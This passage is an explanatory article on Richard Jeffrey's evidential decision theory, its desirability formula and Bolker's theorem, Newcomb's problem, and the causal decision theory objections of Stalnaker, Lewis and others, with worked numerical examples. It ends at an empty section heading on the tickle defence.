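# Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory and Newcomb's problem

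## What did Jeffrey propose in The Logic of Decision?

According to evidential decision theory, a rational person should choose the act that would be the best news if they learned they had done it. Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002), an American philosopher who studied with Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel and spent most of his career at Princeton, set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965 and revised the book in 1983. He finished the first edition during a year at the Institute for Advanced Study at Kurt Gödel's invitation, according to James Joyce's biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*. The theory later became central to a long dispute over Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which an act is evidence for something it cannot affect.

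### Savage's formula

A decision theory specifies which of the acts open to a person they should prefer, given what they believe and value. It represents beliefs as probabilities, numbers between 0 and 1 for how confident the person is, and values as utilities, numbers for how much the person would like things to turn out a certain way. Both are subjective. On the first page of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey wrote that the numbers reflect the agent's actual beliefs and preferences "irrespective of factual or moral justification" (quoted in Hájek 2004, *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*). The theory therefore allows someone to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

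When Jeffrey wrote, the leading account of how to combine the two was that of the statistician Leonard Savage, from 1954. Savage divided a decision into acts, states of the world and consequences. The agent picks the act, the world is in one state or another, and the two together fix the consequence. The expected utility of an act is then

EU(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

where the sum runs over the states S. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* has an everyday case. Taking an umbrella is worth 0 if it rains and −1 if the day stays dry, since carrying it is a nuisance. Leaving it at home is worth −10 in the rain and 0 in the dry. If the probability of rain is 0.3, taking the umbrella comes to 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7 and leaving it to 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3, so you take it.

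This example uses the same probability of rain for both acts. That is harmless because umbrellas don't affect the weather, but in many decisions the act does affect the conditions that determine the outcome.

### Desirability and news value

Jeffrey dropped the threefold division. In his theory acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, things that can be true or false, and an act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. "I take the umbrella" sits alongside "it rains" and "I get wet". In a later chapter, *Decision*, he described the setting as one in which the decision-maker's choices belong to the same space of possibilities as the rest of nature. Instead of expected utility, he assigned each proposition a desirability:

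des(A) = Σ P(E | A) × des(A & E)

The propositions E form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. P(E | A) is the conditional probability of E given A, which is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that A is true. The desirability of A is therefore the average desirability of the ways A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A. The agent should choose the act with the highest desirability.

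"Des" appears on both sides of the equation because each outcome is itself a proposition, with a desirability that can be broken down in turn. Savage, by contrast, needed consequences whose value did not depend on any further probabilities, and one of his examples was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that how good the swim is depends on whether you get cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on whether you drown. Jeffrey's formula does not require this chain of dependence to end.

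Desirability is usually explained as "news value", or how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. According to Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Jeffrey assigned zero to a tautology, which conveys no news, so that good news is positive and bad news negative. The news need not concern anything the agent can do. The theory treats a preference for a sunny day tomorrow over a rainy one in the same way as a preference between two acts.

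Jeffrey's example "Death before dishonor" shows how such preferences work. Let A be that you are dead tomorrow and B that you are dishonoured today, and suppose that you mean to kill yourself if dishonoured. Jeffrey gave the four combinations these values:

| Case | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Dead and dishonoured | 0.33 | 0 |
| Dead, not dishonoured | 0.33 | 1 |
| Alive and dishonoured | 0.01 | −100 |
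| Alive, not dishonoured | 0.33 | 10 |

Death covers two equally probable cases worth 0 and 1, so its desirability is 0.5. Dishonour has a total probability of 0.34, and its desirability is (0.33 × 0 + 0.01 × (−100)) / 0.34, or about −2.9. Escaping dishonour covers two equally probable cases worth 1 and 10, so its desirability is 5.5. The desirability of being alive tomorrow is (0.01 × (−100) + 0.33 × 10) / 0.34, or about 6.8.

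You therefore prefer death to dishonour, yet you also prefer escaping death, with a desirability of 6.8, to escaping dishonour, with a desirability of 5.5. This is possible because a proposition's desirability takes in everything its truth would indicate. Being alive tomorrow is very good evidence that you kept your honour, since you would be unlikely to survive losing it, whereas keeping your honour leaves an even chance that you are dead.

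Before any news arrives, your situation is worth 2.63, the average over all four cases. On Schwarz's scale, which sets this average to zero, death is worth about −2.1, dishonour −5.6, escaping dishonour 2.9, and escaping death 4.1.

### Dominance and the smoker

The formula uses conditional probabilities to handle cases in which the act makes a difference to the state. Jeffrey discusses dominance, the principle that an act is better if it has the better result in every state, in a section of the first chapter of *The Logic of Decision* (1990, paperback of the second edition) called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". His example, which the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) goes through, is nuclear disarmament. There will be either war or peace, and a pacifist may hold that it is better to have disarmed in both cases and conclude that we should disarm whatever the exact values are.

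A believer in deterrence can grant both comparisons and still favor keeping the weapons. If disarming makes war more likely, it may trade a probable armed peace for a probable disarmed war, and the pacifist has not compared those two. Jeffrey held that the argument needs an extra premise, that the probabilities of war and peace are "the same, no matter which act is performed". The pacifist could try to defend this premise by arguing, for example, that the weapons raise the risk of accidental war by as much as they lower the risk of deliberate war. But the argument would then depend on probabilities, which dominance seemed to make unnecessary.

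Savage's "sure-thing principle", a close relative of dominance, has the same gap. In Savage's example, a businessman decides to buy a property because he would want it whether the Democrat or the Republican won the next presidential election. In *The Sure Thing Principle*, Jeffrey (1983) changed the election to one for mayor and supposed that the purchase would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl (2016) quotes this variant in *The Sure-Thing Principle* and adds the supposition that the businessman thinks this Democrat would be a disaster for the city. The property is then a good buy after the election, whoever has won, but a terrible one before it, when the purchase could help the Democrat win.

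In his last book, *Subjective Probability* (2004), Jeffrey illustrated the fallacy with a smoker. The blog post *Marlboro Man* (2009) retells the example. The man reasons that whether he lives long or dies young, he would rather have had the pleasure of smoking, so he smokes. This reasoning does not depend on how dangerous tobacco is, and by the same steps no smoker would ever have a reason to quit.

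Jeffrey's formula blocks the inference. Let s be the value of smoking and L the value of a long life, let a short life without smoking count as 0, and suppose that the values simply add. Then

des(smoke) = s + P(long life | smoke) × L

des(quit) = P(long life | quit) × L

and quitting is the more desirable act exactly when

P(long life | quit) − P(long life | smoke) > s / L.

He should quit if the gain in the probability of a long life exceeds the ratio of the value of smoking to the value of long life. For illustration, let s be 5 and L be 100, so the threshold is 0.05. Quitting has desirability 80 and smoking 65 if the probability of a long life is 0.8 for quitters and 0.6 for smokers. If the probability for smokers were 0.77 instead, smoking would have the higher desirability, 82 to 80. If the probability were the same for both, smoking would be ahead by 5 whatever that probability was,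 and dominance reasoning would be sound.

### Any partition will do

If we apply Savage's formula to the same smoker, with "long life" and "short life" as the states and q as the probability of long life, smoking comes to 100q + 5 and quitting to 100q, so smoking has the higher value for every q. This is not quite fair to Savage, who on Jeffrey's own reading meant his principle only for states that are independent of the act. Such states could be facts about the man's constitution. In one version (the figures are again illustrative), there is a 0.6 probability that he will live long whatever he does, a 0.2 probability that he will live long only if he quits, and a 0.2 probability that he will die young regardless. Smoking then comes to 0.6 × 105 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 65, and quitting to 0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

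Savage's formula now gives the opposite advice, although the man's beliefs and values have not changed, because the states are divided differently. Anyone using it must know which division is proper before calculating. Jeffrey's formula does not require this, because it yields 65 and 80 on either division, so long as the man's constitution is independent of his choice.

This property is called partition invariance, and it holds because regrouping the possibilities changes only the order in which one adds them up. Suppose that, given that you swim, the probability is 0.9 that you get no cramp (worth 10), 0.09 that you get a cramp but survive (worth 0), and 0.01 that you get a cramp and drown (worth −500). If we divide the possibilities by whether you get a cramp, the cramp cases average −50, so the swim is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. If we divide them by whether you drown, the cases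 in which you survive average about 9.09, so the swim is worth 0.99 × 9.09 + 0.01 × (−500), which is also 4.

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, considers this essential to any reasonable theory of choice. Savage's formula is guaranteed to be right only when the act and the state together determine everything the agent cares about, which is almost never true of the decisions people actually face.

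### What Bolker proved

People don't consult a table of numerical desirabilities, so Jeffrey's use of such numbers needs justification. The mathematician Ethan Bolker provided it in 1966 with a representation theorem that starts from preferences alone, a ranking of propositions as better or worse news. Bolker proved that if the ranking meets certain conditions, there is at least one pair of functions, a probability and a desirability related by Jeffrey's formula, such that the agent prefers one proposition to another exactly when the first has the higher desirability.

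The technical conditions require the ranking to be complete and continuous, and to cover a domain in which any proposition can be split into more specific ones, as the swim splits into a swim with cramp and a swim without. Two other conditions impose most of the substantive constraints on the ranking.

Averaging is the condition that if A and B cannot both be true and A is preferred to B, then "A or B" ranks between them. We would expect this of news, because hearing that you have won either a car or a toaster is better than hearing that you have won the toaster and worse than hearing that you have won the car. In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) described his problem as finding all the preference relations that satisfy this condition.

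Impartiality concerns a test for equal probability. The test uses two equally desirable propositions, A and B, and a third, C, that is worse, no two of which can be true together. If A is more probable than B, then "A or C" is better news than "B or C", because A has more weight relative to C than B does. So if the two disjunctions are equally good, A and B must be equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result for every such C.

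Preferences thus carry a good deal of information about probabilities, but they do not fix them. Given one pair (P, des) that fits the agent's ranking, with the tautology at zero, Bolker showed that another pair fits equally well:

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + c × des(X))

des′(X) = des(X) × (1 + c) / (1 + c × des(X))

for any number c that keeps 1 + c × des(X) safely above zero throughout. Suppose for illustration that a good result and a bad one each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities 1 and −1. Setting c at 0.5 turns the probabilities into 0.75 and 0.25 and the desirabilities into 1 and −3. One person thinks the odds even and fears the bad result as much as they hope for the good one. The other is fairly confident but dreads the bad result three times as much. They rank every proposition in the same order, and nothing in their preferences could tell them apart. The probabilities are unique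 only if desirabilities have no upper and no lower bound, as Hájek notes.

Savage's theory yields unique probabilities, but it requires the agent to rank gambles that tie any outcome to any event, such as fine weather tomorrow if this coin lands heads, even though a coin toss cannot affect the weather. Jeffrey asked the agent to rank only propositions, while keeping their actual beliefs about how the world works. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this his theory's main advantage. Jeffrey's theory does not yield unique probabilities, but this did not trouble him, because he thought that most people's beliefs and desires are imprecise anyway and that a set of probability and desirability functions describes them better than a single pair. Joyce, by contrast, concludes that the laws of probability need a defence independent of any theory of preference, since someone can satisfy Bolker's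 conditions on preference and still make judgements of relative likelihood that no probability function fits.

### A theory without causes

Jeffrey's theory does not use the notion of a cause. Skyrms (1990) writes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that the system was originally meant to handle states that depend on acts while avoiding causally loaded concepts. Jeffrey titled one section of the book "Our Theory Is Noncausal", and according to Joyce's biographical entry, he saw this as one of the theory's chief virtues. Pearl, who has spent much of his career on the mathematics of causation, sees it as a mistake. In his view, dominance fails only when the act *causally* affects the state, and probability theory cannot express that restriction.

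The disagreement makes no difference in the smoker's case. He believes that smoking causes cancer, which is why his probability of a long life is lower given that he smokes. But a conditional probability shows only that one thing is evidence of another, whatever the explanation, and in Newcomb's problem the act is evidence of the prediction but doesn't affect it.

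## Why does Jeffrey's rule say to take one box?

Suppose two boxes are in front of you. One is clear and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes, and you keep whatever is inside. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already predicted yours. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. You know all this, and you know that nothing you do now can change what the boxes contain.

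This is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Taking only the opaque box is "one-boxing" and taking both is "two-boxing". The payoffs are:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The calculation

To keep the arithmetic simple, let every dollar be worth the same to you, so that dollar amounts can serve as desirabilities. Suppose also that the predictor is right 99% of the time about people who take one box and 99% of the time about people who take both. Then

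des(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

des(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Learning that you had taken one box would be far better news than learning that you had taken both, because it would make you almost sure that you were a millionaire. Jeffrey's 1965 rule therefore recommends taking one box, though Jeffrey later rejected that conclusion.

The verdict does not depend on the figure of 99%. The desirability of one-boxing is P(million | one box) × 1,000,000. The desirability of two-boxing is P(million | both boxes) × 1,000,000, plus the $1,000 that you are sure to get. So one-boxing is the more desirable act exactly when

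P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes) > 0.001.

This inequality has the same form as the smoker's, with the $1,000 in place of the pleasure of smoking and the million in place of a long life. If the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, with probability r of being right, the probability of getting the million is r for one-boxing and 1 − r for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected value when the difference, r − (1 − r), is greater than $1,000/$1,000,000, which is true whenever r is above 0.5005.

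Under Jeffrey's rule, a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is therefore enough to justify taking one box. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) writes that Nozick presumed everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal doubts this and expects that many people would still take one. Their choice would agree with Jeffrey's rule, which gives an expected value of 600,000 for taking one box and 401,000 for taking both. If Nozick was right about people's reactions, though, Jeffrey's rule is not what attracts them to one-boxing, because it gives no special weight to near-certainty.

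The low threshold also makes the problem less far-fetched. Neal argues that someone with enough money could stage it today, using statistical differences between groups of people to predict their choices. He thinks taking both boxes is plainly the sensible choice in that setting. He makes an exception for near-perfect prediction, which he believes would require simulating the participant's thoughts. You could not then tell whether you were the real participant or the simulated one, and if you were the simulated one, your choice would help to cause the prediction.

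A predictor can be highly accurate overall without Jeffrey's rule favouring one box. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always predicts two-boxing is right 99% of the time, but the million is never there and one-boxing loses $1,000. The rule also uses your own conditional probabilities, given everything you know. Neal discusses a story in which a philosophy student faces a predictor who has asked her only whether she studies philosophy. If she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the million, so Jeffrey's rule recommends taking both boxes.

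### The case for both boxes

The argument for two-boxing doesn't use the predictor's accuracy. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. You are $1,000 better off with both boxes either way, so two-boxing dominates.

But it dominates only if the states are "the million is there" and "the million is not there". We can also divide the possibilities by whether the prediction is right:

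| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates now, because one-boxing is better if the prediction is right and two-boxing is better if it is wrong. Jeffrey's formula still gives 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, as it must on any partition. But the act that Savage's formula favors depends on the partition. With the first pair of states, it gives two-boxing a value 1,000 higher, whatever the probability of the million. With the second pair, and a probability of 0.99 that the prediction is right, it gives one-boxing a value 979,000 higher.

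The proper choice of states depends on what it means for a state to be independent of an act. The prediction has a 0.99 probability of being right whichever act you choose, so whether it is right is probabilistically independent of your choice. Whether the million is in the box is not probabilistically independent of your choice, but it is causally independent, because you can't affect what is in the box. Your choice does determine whether the prediction is right, since the prediction is already fixed.

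Jeffrey allows dominance reasoning only when the probabilities of the possible states are the same for both acts. In Newcomb's problem, the probability of the million is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so this restriction blocks the dominance argument for taking both boxes, as it blocked the pacifist's argument.

Two-boxers agree that dominance needs some restriction, but they think Jeffrey's excludes too much. Disarming might cause a war, but taking the clear box has no effect on whether the other box holds the million. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), traces the disagreement to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers rely on "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", which is almost certainly true. Two-boxers rely on "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand", which is true whatever the opaque box contains.

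### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The strongest argument for Jeffrey's verdict is that one-boxers do better. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, imagines two people, Eva and Casey, who face the problem every month. Each time, they believe it is a one-off and remember no earlier rounds. Eva takes one box and nearly always collects $1,000,000, while Casey takes both and nearly always collects $1,000. Eva ends up much richer, which seems to count against the view that Casey's way of choosing is the rational one.

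Ahmed and Price's main point in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (2011) is that nobody needs to run the experiment to know how it would turn out. Two-boxers can see in advance that people who take both boxes end up with less than one-boxers, and they take both anyway.

An argument for one-boxing only restates Jeffrey's rule if it says that rational people maximise their expected return and calculates that return from probabilities conditional on the act. Wells therefore treats Eva's wealth as a fact that needs explaining. One-boxers explain it by saying that Eva chooses well and Casey chooses badly.

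Lewis, a two-boxer, explained this differently: "the riches were reserved for the irrational". By the time two-boxers chose, there was no million for them to take. Casey usually had a choice between $1,000 and nothing and took the $1,000, while Eva usually had a choice between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 and took the smaller sum.

Wells supports this reply with a variant in which the million goes to people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and gets rich, while green-eyed Green takes both and stays poor. Blue still chooses badly, since he gives up $1,000 a month. But as Wells notes, people know the colour of their own eyes, so they learn nothing about the million from their choice, and under Jeffrey's rule too they should take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, you don't know beforehand which group you belong to, and your choice is your best evidence. One-boxers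 can therefore agree that Blue chooses badly without changing their view of Eva.

Lewis did not think that his reply should persuade one-boxers. He argued that they need not even admit that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave the million only if he expects you to make the choice that is irrational by Jeffrey's rule. If that choice is one-boxing, then the million is almost certainly there if you take one box and almost certainly missing if you take both, so one-boxing is rational by Jeffrey's rule after all. If it is two-boxing, the same reasoning makes two-boxing rational. If the two choices are tied, he never leaves the million, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more and they are not tied.

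By Jeffrey's standard, a choice is rational if the chooser expects it to come with enough extra money, so a story in which an irrational choice foreseeably pays is impossible. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently deny that irrationality could foreseeably pay and two-boxers can consistently affirm it.

### Two attempts to break the standoff

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues against the claim that two-boxers never had an opportunity to get the million. He begins with a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. Jones is about to vote for Obama or McCain. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a pattern of activity that must occur before Jones can choose McCain. If the chip detects the pattern, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. Jones votes for Obama unprompted, and Black does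 nothing. Frankfurt's followers hold that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, because Black would have prevented it.

Ahmed then turns this into a Newcomb problem. Jones has two buttons, M and O. O always pays $1,000, and M normally pays nothing. Black wants everyone who presses M to get a million, so if the chip detects the pattern that precedes pressing M, he resets the machine to pay an extra million whichever button Jones presses. Pressing M corresponds to one-boxing and pressing O to two-boxing. If Black's readiness to act removed the opportunity to vote for McCain, it also removes any opportunity to press M without getting the million. But Jones does have the opportunity to press M, so he has an opportunity to get the million.

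This argument should persuade only those who accept what Frankfurt's followers say about Jones's vote. A two-boxer can reject that, or can reply that Jones had no opportunity to press M either, since the pattern never occurred in his brain. But if Jones could not have pressed M, it is hard to see what choice he had for a decision theory to judge.

The paper *Two-boxing is irrational* instead asks what a two-boxer is trying to achieve. Because he expects to have more money if he takes one box, his aim can't be to end up with the most money or to get at least $1,000. It can only be to get more than he *would* get by one-boxing. The paper allows that this kind of aim can justify an act, but only by giving the agent some further aim that he can state without a "would".

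Suppose you want to make more from a deal than your rival would have made, and you believe he would have made $1 million. Your plain aim is then to make more than $1 million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. Similarly, a two-boxer who has made up his mind believes that the opaque box is empty and that he would get nothing by taking only that box, so his plain aim is to get more than nothing. But he must still admit that if he takes one box, he will almost certainly get more than nothing, so this aim gives him no reason to take both.

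The last step relies on the conditional "if I take one box I will get a million". Lewis had already accepted this conditional but denied that it should guide anyone's choice. A two-boxer who believes the opaque box is empty will say that he wants the $1,000 and that taking the clear box is the only way to get it. To accept the paper's restriction on aims, he would have to give up the kind of reasoning that made him a two-boxer.

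### Whose winnings to compare

The argument from riches requires a comparison between groups of people, and the two sides choose different groups. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on a 2014 book by Ahmed, explains that Ahmed compares people who have the same information when they choose, among whom one-boxers are richer. Schwarz would compare people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, since they can't control the contents. Two-boxers are then always $1,000 richer. Ahmed complains that nobody can justify singling out Schwarz's group without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but thinks the same is true of Ahmed's group.

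Schwarz illustrates the difficulty with a betting example from Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win your bet. Whichever you are told, the Red Sox bet looks $1 better, since it wins $2 rather than $1 or loses $1 rather than $2. Evidential decision theory therefore always favours the Red Sox, and you lose an average of 70 cents per bet. Causal decision theory, which leaves out what an act merely indicates, favours the Yankees, and you gain an average of 70 cents.

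Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of bets. People who bet on the Red Sox do better both among those who have heard that they will win their bets and among those who have heard that they will lose. This defence is reasonable, but it means that counting who ends up richer can no longer settle the matter.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, offers a case designed to avoid complaints about what the players know. The player sees how a fair coin has landed and says "Up" or "Down". An opponent, who has already predicted what the player would say after heads and after tails, hears the answer and guesses how the coin landed. The payoffs to the player are:

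| | Opponent guesses heads | Opponent guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, player says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, player says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, player says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, player says Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says Up. After tails, an evidentialist says Down because she expects the opponent to have foreseen this and to guess tails, which gets her 44. If she said Up, the opponent would probably have foreseen that she says Up every time and would have to guess at random, which would get her 34 on average. But saying Down after tails also reveals when the coin has landed heads, so she gets 40 then and averages 42 overall. Followers of Dmitri Gallow's version of causal decision theory always say Up, so the opponent has to guess at random, and they average 127.

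If we replace the 400 with any positive number below 60, the evidentialists end up richer instead. But that payoff arises only after heads, when everyone says Up anyway. It doesn't affect the choice after tails, the only one on which the two theories disagree. Weatherson concludes that we can compare wealth to learn which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, but not which choice is best now.

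Intuitions about examples don't settle the dispute either. In Elga's short play *Newcomb University* (2020), Professor Causey keeps putting his finger in electrical outlets that predict whether a passer-by will touch them. He keeps getting shocked, while people who leave the outlets alone are fine. If an outlet predicts a touch, it shocks anyone who touches it and gives a worse shock to anyone who doesn't. If it predicts no touch, it shocks nobody and plays a pleasant tune for anyone who touches it. Causey touches the outlets because touching gives a better result whichever prediction was made.

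His colleague Professor Evidentia is about to give a visitor a painful shock for the visitor's own good. The week before, a device predicted whether she would do this, and if it predicted that she would refrain, it gave the visitor twenty shocks. A shock today is therefore evidence that the visitor escaped the twenty, although it can't change whether they happened. The visitor thinks both professors are mad, but the two situations have the same structure, and almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both professors are irrational. Elga suspects that the details of the stories mislead us about at least one of the professors, and he argues that anyone who defends either theory must explain why the opposite verdict is so tempting.

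## How did Newcomb's problem become the main objection to Jeffrey's theory?

Newcomb's problem is older than *The Logic of Decision*. Nozick first heard it in 1963 from Martin Kruskal, a Princeton professor and a friend of Newcomb's, and had it in mind when he wrote his doctoral dissertation that year. He did not publish it until 1969, and philosophers took roughly another decade to develop a rival to Jeffrey's rule.

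### Two principles of choice

Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between dominance and the principle of maximising expected utility. In his notes he credits the point that these principles can diverge to his own dissertation and to Jeffrey's book. But in Jeffrey's example of disarmament, the act may influence the state, whereas in Newcomb's problem it can't.

Nozick briefly stated the later objection in another note. He wrote that Savage was wrong to allow dominance reasoning even where acts influence states, and that Jeffrey was wrong to use conditional probabilities even where acts have no such influence. He added that the notions Jeffrey was proud to do without might be needed to distinguish the two kinds of case. But he admitted that he had used words like "influence" without explaining them, and he was not satisfied with his own attempts at a solution.

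Jeffrey's theory was the natural target because most philosophers in 1969 knew decision theory in his version, as one of the founders of causal decision theory recalls in *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for a reissue of a book by Ellery Eells. Those philosophers did not agree that his theory had failed. Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but that they "divide almost evenly" over what it was, as quoted in the book review *Newcomb's Problem*. When *Scientific American* later invited its readers to send in their choices, 483 of the 652 who replied would have taken one box.

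### Replacing the conditional probability

The first repair came in a private letter. On 21 May 1972 Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher known for his work on conditionals, wrote to David Lewis that he had just discovered Nozick's puzzle. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, proposed to calculate expected utility as

u(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(S)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes S, and "A > S" means "if I did A, S would be true". Jeffrey's formula has P(S | A) in the same place. The two probabilities come apart when an act is a sign of something good that it does nothing to bring about. Stalnaker thought that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing the act.

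He accepted that the act is evidence of what is in the box. Someone who has just taken both boxes should bet that the million is missing, and someone who has taken one box should bet that it is there. But two-boxers have no reason to wish they had chosen differently, since a different choice would have changed only the fair odds on such a bet, not the contents of the box.

Stalnaker also saw that a correlation can have both a causal and a non-causal part, which may reinforce each other or cancel out. His formula counts only the causal part. He imagined a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a shared genetic disposition explains the correlation. The man should use the probability that he would get cancer if he smoked, which is lower than the probability of cancer given that he smokes.

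Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this approach in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a working paper dated January 1976 and published in 1978, which compares the new quantity with Jeffrey's. The approach depends on how we read the word "would". Suppose you took both boxes and got $1,000. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, points out that many people can hear two different claims as true: that if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would be a millionaire, and that if you had taken one box, the prediction would have been the same and you would have nothing. Causal decision theorists need the second reading, which keeps everything fixed except your choice and whatever it influences.

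The formula also had a technical problem. Suppose you can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads, and that there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both certainly false. Each gets probability zero, so the formula values this terrible bet at zero, the same as declining it. Brian Skyrms in 1980 and Lewis in 1981 avoided the problem by using hypotheses about the chances of outcomes. On this approach, if you are sure the coin is fair, the bet is worth −$99.50.

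### The extra thousand

Lewis's version is the easiest to calculate with. He defined a "dependency hypothesis", K, as a maximally specific proposition about how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. You may not know which of these hypotheses is true, but you can't influence which one is, so their probabilities are not conditional on the act:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × des(A & K)

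This is causal expected utility. In Newcomb's problem only two hypotheses matter, one for each possible content of the opaque box. Let m be your probability that the million is there. Then

U(one box) = m × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = m × 1,001,000 + (1 − m) × 1,000 = m × 1,000,000 + 1,000

For any fixed probability m that the opaque box contains $1,000,000, the expected value of taking both boxes is exactly $1,000 higher than that of taking one. If m is 0.99, the values are $990,000 for one box and $991,000 for both. If m is 0.01, they are $10,000 and $11,000. Under Jeffrey's rule, m depends on the act, so the comparison is between $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

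Skyrms described his hypotheses differently, as specifications of the factors outside our influence that bear on the results of our acts. Gallow shows that the formulas of Skyrms, Lewis, and Stalnaker all give the same values under fairly modest assumptions. He also explains that they are causal in that they depend on whether an act makes a difference to the outcome, not on whether it causes the outcome. Suppose you want a window broken, and a rock already in the air will break it if you do nothing. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the first one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the breakage, but the window breaks whatever you do, so causal decision theory gives you no reason to throw.

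Agreement among these formulas helped turn Newcomb's problem from a puzzle into a standard objection. A 1983 doctoral dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory*, listed it among the well-known "causal counterexamples" to theories like Jeffrey's. Another, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory*, argued against any attempt to defend Jeffrey's theory by reconciling it with the causal ones. Jeffrey still had the advantage of Bolker's theorem, which derives his formula from conditions on preference. Armendt set out to give causal decision theory a similar foundation, which would put it on an equal footing with its competitors.

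### Managing the news

In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, Lewis (1988) praised Jeffrey's theory as simple, elegant and powerful, but "not quite right". He objected that it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". One-boxers give up $1,000 to arrange to receive good news about a matter they have no control over. Lewis conceded that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed with him.

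The charge seems more serious in a medical case. In the late 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged scientists to consider whether a gene might both incline people to smoke and, independently, make them prone to lung cancer. We now know that smoking causes cancer, but a smoker who believed Fisher would face a Newcomb problem. Quitting would be good news about his genes and would do nothing for his health. Jeffrey worked through the case in *Decision* with these figures:

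| | Bad gene | Good gene |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of having it | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Probability of smoking, given the gene | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of cancer, given the gene | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Once we know which gene someone has, smoking tells us nothing more about cancer. If we don't know, it tells us a good deal. The probability that he smokes is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, and the probability that he quits is 0.38. Hence

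P(cancer | smoke) = (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.62 ≈ 0.093

P(cancer | quit) = (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.38 = 0.025

Suppose smoking without cancer has a utility of 100, quitting without cancer 95, smoking with cancer 1, and quitting with cancer 0. These utilities are reconstructed, but they reproduce Jeffrey's results. Smoking has a desirability of about 90.8 and quitting about 92.6, so quitting is better by 1.8 under Jeffrey's 1965 rule.

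If the smoker learns that he has the bad gene, smoking is worth 80.2 and quitting 76. If he learns that he has the good one, smoking is worth 99.01 and quitting 94.05. So he knows that he would prefer to smoke whichever gene he turned out to have, yet the rule recommends quitting as long as he doesn't know which one he has.

This reversal occurs because Jeffrey's rule weights the two genes differently for the two acts. The probability of the bad gene is about 0.44 given that he smokes and only 0.08 given that he quits. Causal expected utility uses 0.3 for both acts, which gives 93.4 for smoking and 88.6 for quitting. The smoker who follows Jeffrey's rule gives up a pleasure to have more favorable evidence about a gene he was born with.

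### The tickle defence

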